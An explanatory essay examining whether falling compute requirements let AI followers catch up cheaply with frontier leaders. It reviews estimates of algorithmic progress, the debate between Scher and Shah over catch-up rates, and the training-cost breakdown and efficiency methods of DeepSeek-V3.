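# Lower Compute Cost of Reaching Frontier AI Capability as a Second-Mover Advantage

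## The claim that followers need less compute, and its premises

Training a large AI model takes a vast amount of computation, but the amount needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen year after year. A developer that reaches that level late can do so with less computing power than the first developer needed. Many writers on AI policy treat this as a second-mover advantage, a benefit of following rather than leading, and infer that being first is not worth much for long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes a strong form of the claim. Abiri, a legal scholar who opposes loosening AI rules to win a race with China, argues that efficiency gains let competitors reach the frontier (the best capability anyone has) with far fewer resources, so a first mover's advantage will probably not last long.

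### Training compute, chip-hours and dollars

Engineers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts tokens (words or pieces of words) well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual count covers only the final training run, which produces the final version of the system, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It excludes earlier experiments, failed runs and the work of generating data.

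For most language models a simple estimate works:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, explains where the factor of six comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. So a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

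Outsiders sometimes know only how many chips ran and for how long. To convert this to FLOP, they need the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Epoch AI does this for ImageGPT, an image model whose developer reported roughly 2,500 chip-days of training. At 30 percent of a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

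The dollar cost of training is chip-hours times the price of an hour, which varies with the chip, the year and whether the developer rents or owns. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two functions, one in which hardware turns dollars into operations and another in which algorithms turn operations into performance. Either can improve without the other. If one developer pays a tenth of what another paid, the reason may be cheaper chips, a better-run cluster or a better method, and only the better method lowers the FLOP count. Public debate still tends to focus on dollars, most famously on the reported training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

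### Algorithmic progress, effective compute and leads

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods, architecture and data that give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. The name is slightly misleading, because better data may account for most of the progress, according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. If a new method does with 10²⁴ FLOP what the old one did with 10²⁵, its compute-equivalent gain is ten. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, so a developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old one.

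A developer can use a tenfold efficiency gain to reach the old level of capability with a tenth of the compute, or to reach a level that used to require ten times more compute than it now uses. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) called these the access effect and the performance effect. That paper was about training data, and Pilz and colleagues later applied the distinction to compute. People who cite falling costs as proof that leads cannot last usually consider only the access effect.

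The leader is the first developer to reach a capability level, and a follower is one that reaches it later. The lead is the time between the two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of a leading AI programme and its rival, calls this time the calendar lag and distinguishes it from the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's model is on a given day. When the whole field speeds up, a six-month lag corresponds to a larger capability gap.

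Capability must also be measured, normally by a score on a benchmark, or standard test. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the measured rate of progress seems to depend on the choice of benchmark.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the argument for short leads goes like this:

1. The training compute needed for a fixed capability falls fast.
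2. Followers can obtain the methods that make it fall.
3. What followers save offsets their smaller compute budgets.
4. No other use of compute lets the leader pull away.

Therefore, leads stay short.

Many estimates support premise 1, but they are very uncertain. The Epoch AI essay's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The relevant evidence is a list of models with their release dates, training compute and scores, which shows how the least compute used to reach each score has changed over time. Researchers can also train models with old and new methods side by side. However, leading developers often keep their training compute secret, and some developers tune models to the tests. Training FLOP counts also exclude inference compute, the compute used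 to run a trained model, which may be high for a model that reasons at length before answering even if training it took little compute.

Premise 2 concerns how knowledge spreads, which Abiri says happens through openly released models, leaks and security breaches, and researchers who change employers. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that a frontier company may keep its innovations from spreading, which would make costs fall more slowly for small developers. The paper still predicts that they will catch up in the long run, provided shared progress never stops entirely. One could test the premise by measuring how long a new technique takes to appear in followers' models, or by comparing models from developers who used the same amount of compute at about the same date. If everyone has the same methods, these models should be about equally good. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large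 Language Model Development?* (2026) takes roughly the second approach and separates progress shared across the field from techniques specific to one developer.

Premise 3 has to be tested with evidence on both the size of the saving and the ratio of the two budgets, because a tenfold saving does not make up for a leader's hundredfold larger budget. The evidence also has to show whether the saving is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that it is not, because some methods gain more when a developer trains with more compute, so the biggest developers benefit most from ideas that everyone has. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by contrast, models diminishing returns to extra compute, which eventually allow a developer on a fixed budget to start catching up with a leader whose budget grows exponentially.

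Premise 4 concerns what a leader can do with compute besides a final training run. Researchers need compute for experiments to find and test better algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, so a large stock of chips may help a leader discover new savings as well as use existing ones. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. They make a serious exception for AI systems that improve the algorithms for training their successors, which could produce fast progress and a substantial lead, perhaps even a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to). Judging this premise would require knowing which developers make the important discoveries, how they divide compute between research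 and training, and how much AI assistance speeds up the leader's research compared with everyone else's.

Premises 1 and 2 alone support only the weaker conclusion that any given capability spreads. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, state that falling costs do not imply that the leads of large investors will shrink, because the same fall in costs lets those investors reach new capabilities sooner. A follower can therefore become able to match last year's best model at low cost and still be as far behind the current best model as before.

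### Training later and going second

A follower's compute saving has two parts. The general saving comes from training later, when methods are better, and a leader who trains again at that later date gets it too. The follower-only saving exists only because someone else has already reached the capability, and it is the second-mover advantage in the strict sense. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a test for telling them apart: if a trick helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

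Take two developers, A and B, with equal skill and equal budgets. A reaches some capability, X, with 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP. B trains one year later, and during that year the methods open to anyone improve by a factor of four. (All the numbers in this case are invented.)

In the first case, B knows nothing about A's work. It has no paper to read and no model to query, and it doesn't even know that X is possible. B needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a journalist could truthfully write that B had matched A with a quarter of the compute. But A would also need 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it trained again in the same month. B needed less compute because it trained a year later, and it gained nothing from being second.

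Now suppose B can see what A has done. B knows that X is reachable, has some idea of how to get there, and can distill A's model by sending it questions and training on the answers. Suppose this halves the compute B needs.

| Training run | FLOP needed to reach X | General saving | Follower-only saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first year | 10 × 10²⁴ | none | none |
| A again, one year later | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4× | none |
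| B, one year later, without sight of A | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4× | none |
| B, one year later, with sight of A | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 4× | 2× |

The least compute used to reach X falls eightfold over the year. This is the catch-up rate, and it combines the two savings. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why they are hard to separate. Catch-up can be measured from release dates, scores and compute estimates, but measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well older methods would have done with far more compute. The post gives two reasons why catch-up might be faster than frontier progress. The first is distillation, and the second is a "fast-follower or proof-of-concept effect", in which one developer's success shows the others that a capability is achievable.

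The table overstates B's advantage in one respect. A could also use little compute to train a model on its own model's answers, and developers do make smaller versions of their models this way. But A already has X. It wants the next level up, and no model at that level exists for it to learn from. Distillation therefore fits badly into the idea of effective compute. As the Epoch AI essay notes, it reduces the compute needed for capabilities that some model already has, without making higher ones reachable with the same compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes this limit in its equations, where the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader, and diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

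Copying a method differs from copying answers. If B reconstructs a technique that A had kept secret, B only becomes as efficient as A, which already has the technique. But B avoids the experiments, including the failed ones, that A ran to find it. Those can take a lot of compute, which the usual FLOP count leaves out because it covers only the final training run. Leaders also copy smaller developers by reading their papers, and can study any models those developers release openly.

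### A rival with similar compute and a developer with much less

A and B had equal budgets, and some real followers are in that position. For a rival of this kind premise 3 hardly matters, since it has no shortfall to make up. What counts is how soon it learns what the leader knows, plus the time it takes to act on it. Epoch AI supposes that a new training run might take three months, so even a rival that understood everything on release day would arrive some months late. Once level, it has the budget for the next step and may well take the lead. Pilz and colleagues would put both firms in a single group, the large compute investors, and their finding that this group tends to stay ahead leaves open which member of it is in front. (Their basic model also assumes constant budgets and equal access to every improvement.)

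Other followers have far less compute. According to Epoch AI, the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A firm can move from one kind of follower to the other if it gets more chips.

For the poorer follower, some arithmetic shows what the general saving can do. Let the leader have *k* times the follower's compute, keep both budgets constant, and let the methods open to everyone improve by a factor *r* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once methods have improved *k*-fold:

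lag in years = log *k* / log *r*

With a tenfold shortfall and tenfold yearly progress, the lag is one year. At the ends of Epoch AI's range, it would be about seven months if yearly progress is fiftyfold, or a little over three years if it is twofold. If followers alone can cut their compute needs by a factor of *s*, the effective shortfall shrinks from *k* to *k*/*s*, so a threefold saving would cut the one-year lag to about six months. The formula assumes that methods help equally at every scale. If they help more at large scale, the real lag is longer.

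The lag also recurs at every capability level. By the time the follower matches the leader's old model, the leader has used the same better methods to move on. If no savings are available only to followers, the leader still has *k* times the follower's effective compute. Fast general progress can therefore shorten the lead in months, even without a second-mover advantage, while the gap at any given time stays the same.

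## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

The faster the compute needed for a given capability falls, the sooner a follower with a small budget can reach it. Published estimates of this decline range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. Some of that spread is uncertainty, but much of it arises because researchers have measured different quantities and called them all "algorithmic progress".

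### What the catch-up rate counts

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the least compute known to reach a capability falls each year. It has to be measured separately for each benchmark score. A researcher lists every model that has reached the score, with its release date and training FLOP, and tracks the lowest FLOP so far. If that minimum was 10²⁵ FLOP one September and 10²⁴ the next, the catch-up rate for that score was 10×.

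Some papers give the rate as a halving time and others as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/*h*) a year, so a halving time of eight months corresponds to 2.8× a year. A rate of 1.21 orders of magnitude a year corresponds to 10^1.21, or 16×.

Algorithmic progress at the frontier is how much more compute a developer would need to build today's best model with an earlier year's methods. Nobody has run that experiment. If someone in 2012 had used enough compute to reach today's frontier with a 2012 design, that model would have been the first to get there, and later models would be catching up with it. Researchers instead train a series of smaller models with the old method, fit a curve to how performance rises with compute (a scaling law), and extend it to larger compute budgets. The extension can be very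 long. Epoch AI points out that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* draws conclusions about 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stop at 10¹⁸.

Copying can make catch-up faster than frontier progress. But if extra compute improves capability less and less at the frontier, an old method might need an enormous amount of compute to match today's best model, and frontier progress would then be faster than catch-up.

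### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The team collected results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured capability by how well a model predicts the next token in three standard collections of text: the Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia.

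They did not look for record-low models. They began with a known scaling law for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or prediction error. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The team then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, so a model released *t* years after the start counts as having N × e^(g₁t) parameters and D × e^(g₂t) tokens. Fitting the formula to the data gives the growth rates g₁ and g₂. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add together, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(g₁ + g₂) years.

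The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 per year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten versions that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

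The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. It is also a residual, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for measured inputs.

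The formula also treats every developer in a given year as equally good. Parker Whitfill, in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), objects that developers choose how much compute to spend after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If those with better methods also train on more data, the fit credits the data with what the methods achieved. The bias could go either way, and Epoch AI concedes that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. It now gives the 2024 result an interval of 1.5× to 64×, having rerun the analysis on updated data. (Whitfill also found a bug in the code, which hardly changed the numbers.)

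Another reason not to compound the rate over many years is that it implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They add that their work is not compelling evidence that very small models using every modern method can match much larger ones.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Prediction error on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or do mathematics. Benchmarks that test such skills directly rarely last, because within a year or two the best models all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score depends on the gap between them:

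score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets its steepness for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the team estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65.

Their main estimate assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

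C = k log F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the methods. Meta's Llama models come in families that share methods and data but differ in training compute, so within a family b is constant and the slope gives k. Three families of four models each gave an average k of 0.168. Using this value, the team calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

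The estimate depends heavily on those twelve models. If k is small, adding compute improves capability only a little, so better methods must explain most of the gains. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the team does not know why Llama 3.1 differs so much. The full range runs from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×.

In an appendix, the team measures catch-up directly. It took bands of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each, and then picked out the later models in the same band that used less compute than any before. If a band had at least three such models, the team fitted a line. Across ten overlapping bands, the compute needed fell by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The team calls the method "quite unreliable" and trusts it less than its main one, partly because of cases like GPT-5 and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's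 company xAI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the compute. At that pace, compute would fall by a factor of 5¹² in a year, or about 240 million. The gap between the two models mostly reflects the large amount of compute xAI had used.

An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gives a third figure, 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Separating the effects of compute and methods in a regression is hard because both improved together over the period.

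### A line through the record-low models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses that appendix's method as its main one. Aaron Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index averaged ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, Scher found the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew the best-fitting line through them.

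| Score reached | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 |
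| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× | 0 |

The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. Scher also took a mean of the slopes, giving more weight to the levels he trusted more, and got 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which the paper's title rounds up.

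In the data, 31 models score 30 points or more. Five of them set a record for low compute, the first on 24 December 2024 and the last on 10 September 2025. The line through these five falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, which gives the 17× in the table. But the records span only 260 days, or 0.71 of a year, and over that time the line falls by 0.71 × 1.22 = 0.87 orders of magnitude, or about 7.4×. The 17× figure assumes that the same pace would hold for a full year.

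The same arithmetic explains the extreme figure at 45 points. The records there span 205 days, over which the line falls about 330-fold, equivalent to 30,000-fold over a year. Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but as Scher says, nobody improved methods by an order of magnitude in that week. Leaving out this level, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the headline weighted mean from 57× to about 25×.

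Scher checked the rate of 57× a year against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimated that training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 72 billion parameters × 18 trillion tokens, plus a tenth for post-training). Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on the tests when it reasoned before answering. At 57× a year, this elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, close to the actual gap. However, Scher chose the pair partly because both models were near the record for efficiency when they were released.

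The method is sensitive to errors in the compute figures because it picks the lowest ones. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year, until Scher found that the database had wrong figures for a couple of models. Using only the compute estimates Epoch AI is most confident in gives a weighted mean of 47× a year and a median of 13×. Most of the other variants Scher tried gave between 10× and 100×.

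His overall estimate is lower than the headline figure. Taking the earlier literature into account, he expects about 20× over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. One reason for his caution was price trends, which he read as a small point against the highest training figures. He calculated that the price per token fell about 82× a year, but this ignores how many tokens a model uses. *Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which he relied on for a figure that accounts for token use, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by 5× to 10× a year.

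### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, disputed the result in the comments on Scher's post. He suspected that it came largely from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a lot of compute. If a line starts from an inefficient model, almost any competent later model will look like a breakthrough. Shah wanted separate figures for catching up with models like these and with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

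When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. He also pointed to the levels at 30, 35 and 40 points, which don't include either model and still show 16× to 26× a year. Shah agreed that his claim had been wrong. He added that the mean had dropped a lot for removing what was really one influential model, Grok 3, so he preferred the median.

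Part of the problem remains, because many closed models have no usable compute estimate. Scher gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model in Grok 3's capability tier and plausibly used less compute. Including o1 would make the trend line for that tier start lower and fall more slowly. Shah thought that omitting models would more often lower the estimated rate of decline, since some of them might have set efficiency records.

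Shah also took the scatter between levels as a sign that the method is unreliable. Under slightly different rules about which models to include, estimates for single levels ranged from 1.2× to 19,000×, and a version that included Grok 4 produced figures in the billions and higher. Scher replied that he did not trust any particular number either. He had previously believed the rate was 3× a year, and he raised his estimate because nearly every way of analyzing the data gave a higher figure. This seems a fair reason to abandon 3× for catch-up, but it helps little in choosing between, say, 10× and 50×.

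Two of Shah's points are that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and that more test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as limitations. The Rosetta Stone paper has some evidence on how much tuning matters. It compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers publicise with estimates from benchmarks they don't. The publicised benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, which is small next to the best models' improvement of 0.55 units a year and could easily be due to chance. The comparison can't detect tuning that raises scores on both sets equally.

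Scher and Shah disagreed more deeply about reasoning models. Later models in the data tend to work through a problem at length before answering, which raises their scores but uses more inference compute. Scher saw this as ordinary algorithmic progress, no different from the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Shah replied that people care about training compute because it used to be a good proxy for cost, and that with reasoning models it no longer is. The two Qwen models support Shah's point. The newer one took an eleventh of the training compute, but by Scher's rough estimate, running it through the whole index costs about $38, eleven times the older one's $3.40.

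Whether that matters depends on the use. Scher had dangerous uses in mind, and cited a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, a price that could rise tenfold without deterring many attackers. Shah thought it better to look at the hardest tasks that are worth money today, where the total cost of running a model is high enough to matter. Shah's test is the relevant one for a company trying to take a leader's customers, because a follower that saves on training but pays far more for every answer may not spend less overall.

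By the end, the two disagreed less than they had seemed to. Shah agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up, because estimates based only on pre-training leave out distillation and post-training.

### A forecast for 29 September 2026

Both men forecast the least training compute that any model would have used to reach 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

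Shah estimated about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80 percent interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. That is a fall of 12.7×, with an interval of about 4× to 63×. Scher estimated 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of 20×, with an interval of 2× to 200×. Shah expected this target to overstate the kind of catch-up he cared about, for the reasons he had given about tests and reasoning.

The date has passed, but nobody seems to have published a result. Checking the forecasts would require a reliable compute figure for every small model that reaches the score, and the score would have to mean what it did in 2025. Scher expected the benchmarks in the index to change, which would make 65 points a different target. A result would also do little to show which forecast was better, because both intervals include everything from 4× to 63×.

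### Estimates and evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's February 2026 best guess of about tenfold a year, which rests on the studies above, is still the newest overall figure. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, seems to have no newer estimate up to mid-September. Other documents from 2026 reuse older numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3× to 60×. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four earlier estimates for its baseline, including the 8.4-month halving time for language models, a nine-month halving time for image recognition, and a fall of 3.2× a year in the cost of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

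Agreement among these figures is weaker support than it looks, partly because the estimates are not fully independent. Anson Ho was lead author on the 2024 and 2025 papers and wrote the Epoch AI essay, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute database. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post whose author disclaims expertise, adds that rates near 3× or 4× a year can match by coincidence. One rate may describe training and another the running of finished models, and the two have different causes.

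*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, measures capability by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, this task length increased with training compute at a similar rate, and the paper uses that relation to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. Epoch AI estimates 2× to 5× a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute and scores much higher on a general-knowledge test.

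In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect for a fixed amount of pre-training compute, given the post-training methods of the time, and whether that score changes over time. Using six benchmarks and about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated a boundary near the top of the scores at each level of compute. On four of the benchmarks, a boundary estimated from earlier models fitted later ones with an error below 2 percent, but in mathematical reasoning the boundary kept rising.

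If a boundary doesn't move, the compute needed for a score near it isn't falling much, so this result is hard to reconcile with a uniform catch-up rate of 16× or more. Zhang and colleagues used a high percentile of models rather than the single most efficient one, which makes their measure less sensitive to outliers but means it misses a lone developer who does much better than everyone else. The measured rate also depends on the benchmarks. An index weighted towards recent tests of reasoning and tool use will show fast catch-up, because few developers were training for those skills in 2023.

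Comparisons over very long periods also give lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. The cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5× a year, and the post attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. That split between causes is a guess, and nobody claims that nanochat is the cheapest possible way to match GPT-2. Still, a tenfold fall every year would compound to ten-million-fold over seven years, far more than any known comparison shows.

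### How 3× and 60× can both be right

The 2024 study found that pre-training methods improve by 3× a year. Epoch AI estimates that training models to reason gave a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. If that gain came within a two-year window, it would multiply each year's improvement by an average of about 3.2, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10. A researcher who measured only pre-training would still report 3× a year, while one who counted both gains over those two years would report nearly 10× a year. Both figures would be correct, but the higher rate would continue only if someone found another gain of the same size.

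Distillation can raise the measured rate further, since the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Scher keeps distilled models in his data on purpose, arguing that real followers will use whatever models exist. The Rosetta Stone team leaves them out of its main estimate, because it wants the relation between a model's own training compute and its capability. (Putting them back made little difference, 5× instead of 6×.)

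Estimates also depend on whether they track typical models or record-setting ones. A curve fitted through all models shows the field's overall trend, while following the record reflects whichever developer did best at each date and any model whose compute has been underestimated. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds both kinds of estimate in one dataset. Over the period it covers, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000×, while improvements shared by all developers account for only 7.5×.

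These choices can change the estimated length of a lead by a year or more. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by about 25 months if the compute needed falls 3× a year, ten months at 16× and less than seven at 57×. The faster rates describe the most efficient follower, identified after the fact and judged by benchmark scores. A follower that has to develop its own methods, or whose customers won't pay for long reasoning, will probably take longer.

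## What DeepSeek-V3's training cost shows

People who argue that followers can catch up cheaply often point to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, released the model in late December 2024. On many tests it matched the best American models that answered without long reasoning, and DeepSeek said training it cost less than $6 million. That figure is credible for the final training run, but the size of the saving depends on which earlier model one compares it with, and on whether one compares the costs of single training runs or of whole companies.

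### What the $5.6 million covers

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek lists the chip-hours for each stage of training and prices them at an assumed $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

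The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made to comply with American export rules. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 H800s. Context extension then prepared the model to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Because the $2 rental price is an assumption, the total is not an amount DeepSeek paid.

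DeepSeek also wrote that the figure leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (Ablation experiments remove or change one component to see how much it contributes.) The figure doesn't include the training of other models used to make DeepSeek-V3, either. For post-training, DeepSeek generated example answers with an internal model from its R1 series of reasoning models and the older DeepSeek-V2.5.

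V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Anyone can download the model and check the number of parameters, but outsiders can't check the number of tokens, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. The chip-hours are a partial check. If the FLOP figure is right, each chip performed about 340 trillion operations a second during pre-training. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens, figures that the software developer Simon Willison compared with DeepSeek's when V3 came out. By the same formula, Llama used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 330 trillion operations a second per chip, so the speed implied by DeepSeek's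 numbers is ordinary.

### Where the saving came from

Training Llama took eleven times as many chip-hours and FLOP as training V3. The chips ran at nearly the same rate and both models were trained on about the same amount of text, so almost all of the difference comes from the number of parameters used for each token, which is 405 billion in Llama and 37 billion in V3.

V3 can use so few because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. In nearly every layer, DeepSeek replaced this block with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 for each token according to how well they match it. The model can store what it learns in 671 billion parameters while using the compute of a much smaller model.

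Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on giving each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only its chance of selection. After every training step, the bonus goes down if the expert received too many tokens and up if it received too few. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, the method raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 40.2 to 46.3, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

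Another method, multi-token prediction, helps the model learn more from the same text by training it to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of one. On a model of similar size, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 and again lowered the MMLU score by about a point. A small extra module predicts the second token, and DeepSeek can remove it after training, so the finished model needs no more compute to run.

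DeepSeek also did most of its multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. However, 8-bit numbers cover such a narrow range that a few very large values can ruin the precision of all the others. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affects the precision of only its own group, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

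The slow links between H800s were a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. This traffic would otherwise have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip compute one piece of work while the data for another is in transit. The company also limited each token to four machines and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.

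Better scheduling and 8-bit arithmetic reduce the chip-hours needed for training, but not the FLOP count. DeepSeek's chips ended up only about as fast as Meta's, which suggests that these gains mostly offset the extra communication that a mixture of experts requires.

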